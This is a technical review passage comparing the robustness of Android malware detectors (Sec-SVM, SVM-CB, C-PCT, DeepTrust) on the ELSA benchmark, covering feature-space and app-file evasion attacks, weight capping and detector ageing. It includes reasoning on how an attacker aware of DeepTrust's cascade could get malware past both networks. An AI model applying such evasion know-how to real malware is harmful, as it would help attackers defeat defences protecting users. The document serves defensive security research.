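On a shared test in 2025, Sec-SVM withstood attacks better than Drebin's ordinary SVM but far less well than DeepTrust, a sequence of neural networks. Without an attack, Sec-SVM did slightly worse than Drebin. SVM-CB, which caps only the weights of features whose link to malware shifts over time, was much easier to evade than Sec-SVM.

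### The benchmark

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) argues that a lack of comprehensive evaluation frameworks makes it hard to know how robust Android malware defences are. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU research project, has built a benchmark to make defences easier to compare, and ran it as a competition at the 2025 IEEE SaTML conference. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, included Demontis and Biggio, who had helped develop Sec-SVM. The competition used Drebin and Sec-SVM as baselines.

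Every entry trains on the same 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The test apps are newer, dating from January 2020 to June 2022. An app counts as malicious if at least ten VirusTotal scanners flag it and as benign if none do. The organisers left out apps with one to nine detections, which are probably the hardest to classify, so detection rates may be higher than they would be in practice.

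| Track | What happens to the test apps | What decides the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space attack | The attack changes up to 25, 50 or 100 features in each malicious app's feature list | Detection rate after 100 changes |
| Problem-space attack | The attack alters the app files | Detection rate after the attack |
| Change over time | Nothing | F1 score, summarised over four successive test sets |

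The first two tracks use 1,250 malicious and 5,000 benign apps. An entry may flag at most 50 (1%) of the benign apps. The third track has no such limit.

Both attacks use a genetic algorithm guided by the detector's score, as does the query attack in *DroidBreaker*. The feature-space attack draws its first candidates from features found in benign apps, and it can add but not remove some types of feature. ELSA describes this attacker as knowing the model, but according to *DeepTrust* the search uses only the feature list and the detector's score. An attacker who knew a linear detector's weights could follow the greedy order and do at least as well, so Sec-SVM's results may overstate its white-box robustness.

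The problem-space attack can insert material from benign apps or disguise parts of the malware, for example by renaming a screen. It tries each change on a copy of the app and discards those that cause errors when the app is rebuilt. The tests in *DroidBreaker* showed that an app can build and still crash, so some of the evasive apps may not work.

### Sec-SVM's advantage under attack

*DeepTrust*, the paper that introduces the winner of the first track, gives these results. The last four columns show detection rates after each attack.

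| Detector | Benign apps flagged | No attack | 25 feature changes | 50 feature changes | 100 feature changes | Altered app files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

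After 25 changes, Sec-SVM still caught 187 of the 1,250 malicious apps, while Drebin caught six. However, about 80% of the malware that Sec-SVM had caught before the changes now evaded it. Sec-SVM's detection rate on unmodified malware was also about two percentage points lower than Drebin's.

The benchmark may miss the range in which capping weights helps most. Its lightest attack allows 25 changes, but the white-box attack in *DroidBreaker* needed only about six on average to evade Sec-SVM. A test with five or ten changes would probably show a larger gap between Sec-SVM and Drebin.

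The detectors also differ in how readily they flag apps. DeepTrust flagged 49 benign apps, almost the maximum, and Sec-SVM only 22. With a lower threshold, Sec-SVM could have caught more malware, with or without an attack. One of DeepTrust's two networks also flagged 22 benign apps when tested alone, so it makes a fairer comparison. It detected 75.5% of unmodified malware, then 17.0%, 9.6% and 4.3% as the number of changes rose. Although it was trained partly on altered feature lists, it was hardly more robust than Sec-SVM, which is a single weighted sum.

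C-PCT addresses a different problem, which Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call security regression. When a detector learns from new apps, it can start to miss malware that it used to catch, even if its overall performance improves. Their method adds a penalty for moving away from the previous version's outputs:

[α + β·(1 if the old version was right, otherwise 0)] × ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

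With the settings used, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong on apps that the old version classified correctly. On ELSA data, the penalty reduced the share of malware that the detector stopped catching after an update from 3.2% to 1.1% for a neural network and from 6.1% to 1.7% for a linear SVM.

This penalty isn't designed to resist an attacker, and C-PCT was nearly as easy to evade as Drebin in the feature-space test. It is therefore surprising that C-PCT came second on altered app files. The two attacks can make different changes, and the changes possible in real apps may have exploited C-PCT's weaknesses less effectively, but the published results don't show whether this explains the ranking.

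### Did the attack suit DeepTrust's cascade?

DeepTrust combines two neural networks with the same structure but different training. Both were trained on samples altered to fool them, with up to 100 features changed for the first network and up to 75 for the second. The first was also trained on softened labels, each halfway between the true label and a random forest's estimate. If the first network gives an app a score of at least 0.78, that score is final. Otherwise, the system uses the second network's score if it is at least 0.5 or if a separate anomaly detector reaches its own threshold. In all other cases, it uses the first network's score. The system labels an app as malware if the final score is at least 0.5. The idea is that an attacker will struggle to deceive both networks at once because they represent the data differently.

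The cascade caught more malware than its first network alone after 50 and 100 changes, and slightly less after 25, with fewer false alarms. Alone, the first network caught 47.0% of malware after 25 changes, 26.6% after 50 and 12.4% after 100, but it flagged 1.7% of benign apps, more than the competition allowed.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a network trained on altered samples caught 31.4% of malware after 25 changes. Averaging its score with an ordinary network's lowered the detection rate to 21.3%, while a cascade of the two raised it to 40.1%. The cascade caught more partly because it flagged apps more readily, including 1.7% of benign apps, compared with 0.5% for the average.

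The benchmark's attack runs the same search against every detector, without adapting it to the cascade. The search uses only the final score, which can rise even when the attack is making progress. For example, if the first network gives an app 0.80 and the second gives it 0.95, a change that lowers the first score to 0.70 passes the decision to the second network and raises the final score from 0.80 to 0.95. A search for low scores will probably discard that change.

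An attacker who knew the design could look for changes that lower both networks' scores. Under the published rule, getting both below 0.5 is always enough to evade detection, whatever the anomaly detector's output, and returning to the first network at the end doesn't make this harder. *DeepTrust* reports no attack of this kind.

The defence, however, was adapted to the attack. DeepTrust's developers chose the training settings partly by the detection rate on validation apps after feature-space attacks with 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same limits as in the competition. They then picked the combination of networks that best resisted such attacks.

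McFadden and colleagues found that a detector can resist one attack and still be vulnerable to another. The greedy attack that evaded Sec-SVM almost every time evaded DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, only 25% of the time. Their learned attack, which had the same pieces of benign code and the same limit of 20 queries, evaded DRMD 90% of the time.

DeepTrust's result on altered app files is especially hard to interpret. Of the 979 malicious apps that DeepTrust had caught, the attack got only eight past it, although changing 25 features in the feature list was enough for more than 400 to evade it. Evasive feature lists therefore existed for many of these apps, but the attack may have lacked the changes needed to produce them in a real app, or jumps in the final score may have misdirected its search.

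Herzog and colleagues adapted an attack to their own detector, MalSets. MalSets converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. It then computes the score as a weighted sum of these values with no negative weights, so adding features can never lower the score. Their white-box attack calculates exactly how much each piece of benign code would change the score, but it got no malware past the detector, as the design guarantees. That guarantee covers only additions, whereas ELSA's attacks can also remove or disguise some features.

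### Capping only the features that change

SVM-CB (SVM with custom bounds) has weight limits like Sec-SVM's, but for a different purpose. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, wanted to slow the decline in a detector's performance as apps change. They start from the average score of malware in month t:

average score = b + Σ wⱼ pⱼ(t)

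where pⱼ(t) is the share of that month's malware that contains feature j. They fit a straight line to each feature's monthly shares and call its slope mⱼ. The feature's temporal stability, or T-stability, is

δⱼ = wⱼ × mⱼ

The sum of these values over all features approximates how much the average malware score changes per month. A strongly negative δⱼ means that the feature is shifting malware scores towards the benign side, because malware is either gaining a feature that the detector treats as benign or losing one that it treats as suspicious.

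| Feature | Weight | Monthly change in the share of malware that has it | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of Google's home page | −0.44 | +4.9 points | −0.021 |
| Listening for the message that an app was installed | 0.70 | −3.2 points | −0.022 |
| Use of the DES cipher | 0.49 | −1.8 points | −0.009 |
| A screen named com_feiwoone_coverscreen_SA | 1.14 | −0.9 points | −0.010 |

The last two rows show how the measure combines weight and change. The cipher is disappearing from malware twice as fast as the screen, but the screen has more than twice the weight, so they contribute about equally to the decline.

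Angioni and colleagues calculated these values with an ordinary SVM trained on apps from 2014. Only about 100 of its 465,608 features had a T-stability far below zero. They then trained a new SVM, clipping the weights of the 100 features with the lowest T-stability to between −r and r after each training step. They tried r values of 0.8 and 0.2.

The detectors were then tested on apps from 2015 and 2016 without retraining. The ordinary SVM caught 76.4% of malware in month 1 but only 28.8% in month 16, and recovered to 45.3% by month 21. With the tighter cap on feature weights, detection started below 70%, stayed mostly between 50% and 60%, and fell to 35.8% in month 22. With the looser cap, it fell from 69.4% to 43.2% over the same period. When only false positive rates of up to 5% were considered, both capped versions overtook the ordinary SVM around month 10.

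### Why the uncapped weights matter

In the ELSA competition, SVM-CB and Sec-SVM caught exactly the same share of unmodified malware. After 25 feature changes, Sec-SVM caught more than three times as much malware as SVM-CB. SVM-CB flagged almost twice as many benign apps, so a greater tendency to flag apps can't explain Sec-SVM's advantage.

The basic guarantee, f(x)/k, explains this. Capping 100 weights doesn't lower k if a large weight remains on any other feature that an attacker can change. SVM-CB caps the weights of features that malware was already gaining or losing in the training data, but an attacker can choose any others, including benign features that malware authors have so far ignored.

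The SVM-CB training objective published by Angioni and colleagues also lacks the usual penalty on the size of the weights, so it doesn't penalize moving weight from the 100 capped features to a few uncapped ones.

*DeepTrust* reports identical results in the feature-space track for SVM-CB with a cap of 0.8 and with a cap of 0.2. Unless one row of its table repeats the other by mistake, tightening the cap had no effect on robustness. This is plausible if the attacks relied on features outside the capped group.

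### Sec-SVM as malware changes

Sec-SVM scored slightly lower than Drebin on the third track, even though its cap on every feature's weight also limits the features that change over time and so might be expected to help it age better. The scores summarise F1 over the four test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Score on the track for change over time |
|---|---|
| Drebin | 79.3 |
| DeepTrust | 78.2 |
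| Sec-SVM | 77.1 |
| SVM-CB, cap of 0.2 | 76.0 |
| SVM-CB, cap of 0.8 | 75.9 |
| C-PCT | 61.6 |

A single summary score can't show whether Sec-SVM declined faster than Drebin or started lower. In the other tracks, Sec-SVM's detection rate on unmodified malware was about two percentage points lower than Drebin's, so a lower start could account for much of the gap.

SVM-CB did worse than Drebin on the problem it was designed for, possibly because the test period was too short. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each year up to 2025. Bounding the unstable features, as SVM-CB does, lowered Drebin's F1 score in the first four years and raised it from the fifth year on.

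| Test year | Drebin | Drebin with unstable features bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 85.8 | 82.4 |
| 2016 | 81.1 | 78.2 |
| 2018 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| 2019 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| 2022 | 61.6 | 68.7 |
| 2025 | 59.5 | 63.6 |

ELSA's test apps are at most two and a half years newer than its training data, a range in which bounding lowered the score in this test. Angioni and colleagues found a much earlier crossover, at about ten months, so the timing depends on the data and the measure. Still, an operator who retrains every year has little reason to accept a lower score at first for a higher one several years later.

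Zheng and colleagues attribute the early loss to a constraint that favours stable features over informative ones. Their method trains a neural network to rely on patterns that hold across periods of the training data. It raised the network's score in every test year, from 85.9 to 92.8 in 2015 and from 61.6 to 65.4 in 2025.

Capping weights also can't help with features that appear only after training, because the detector has no weights for them. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period, from mid-2022 to the end of 2024, never occurred in the training year. Drebin and Sec-SVM shared a list of 10,000 features in those tests that covered a median of only 27% of an app's strings, and both detectors ignored the rest.
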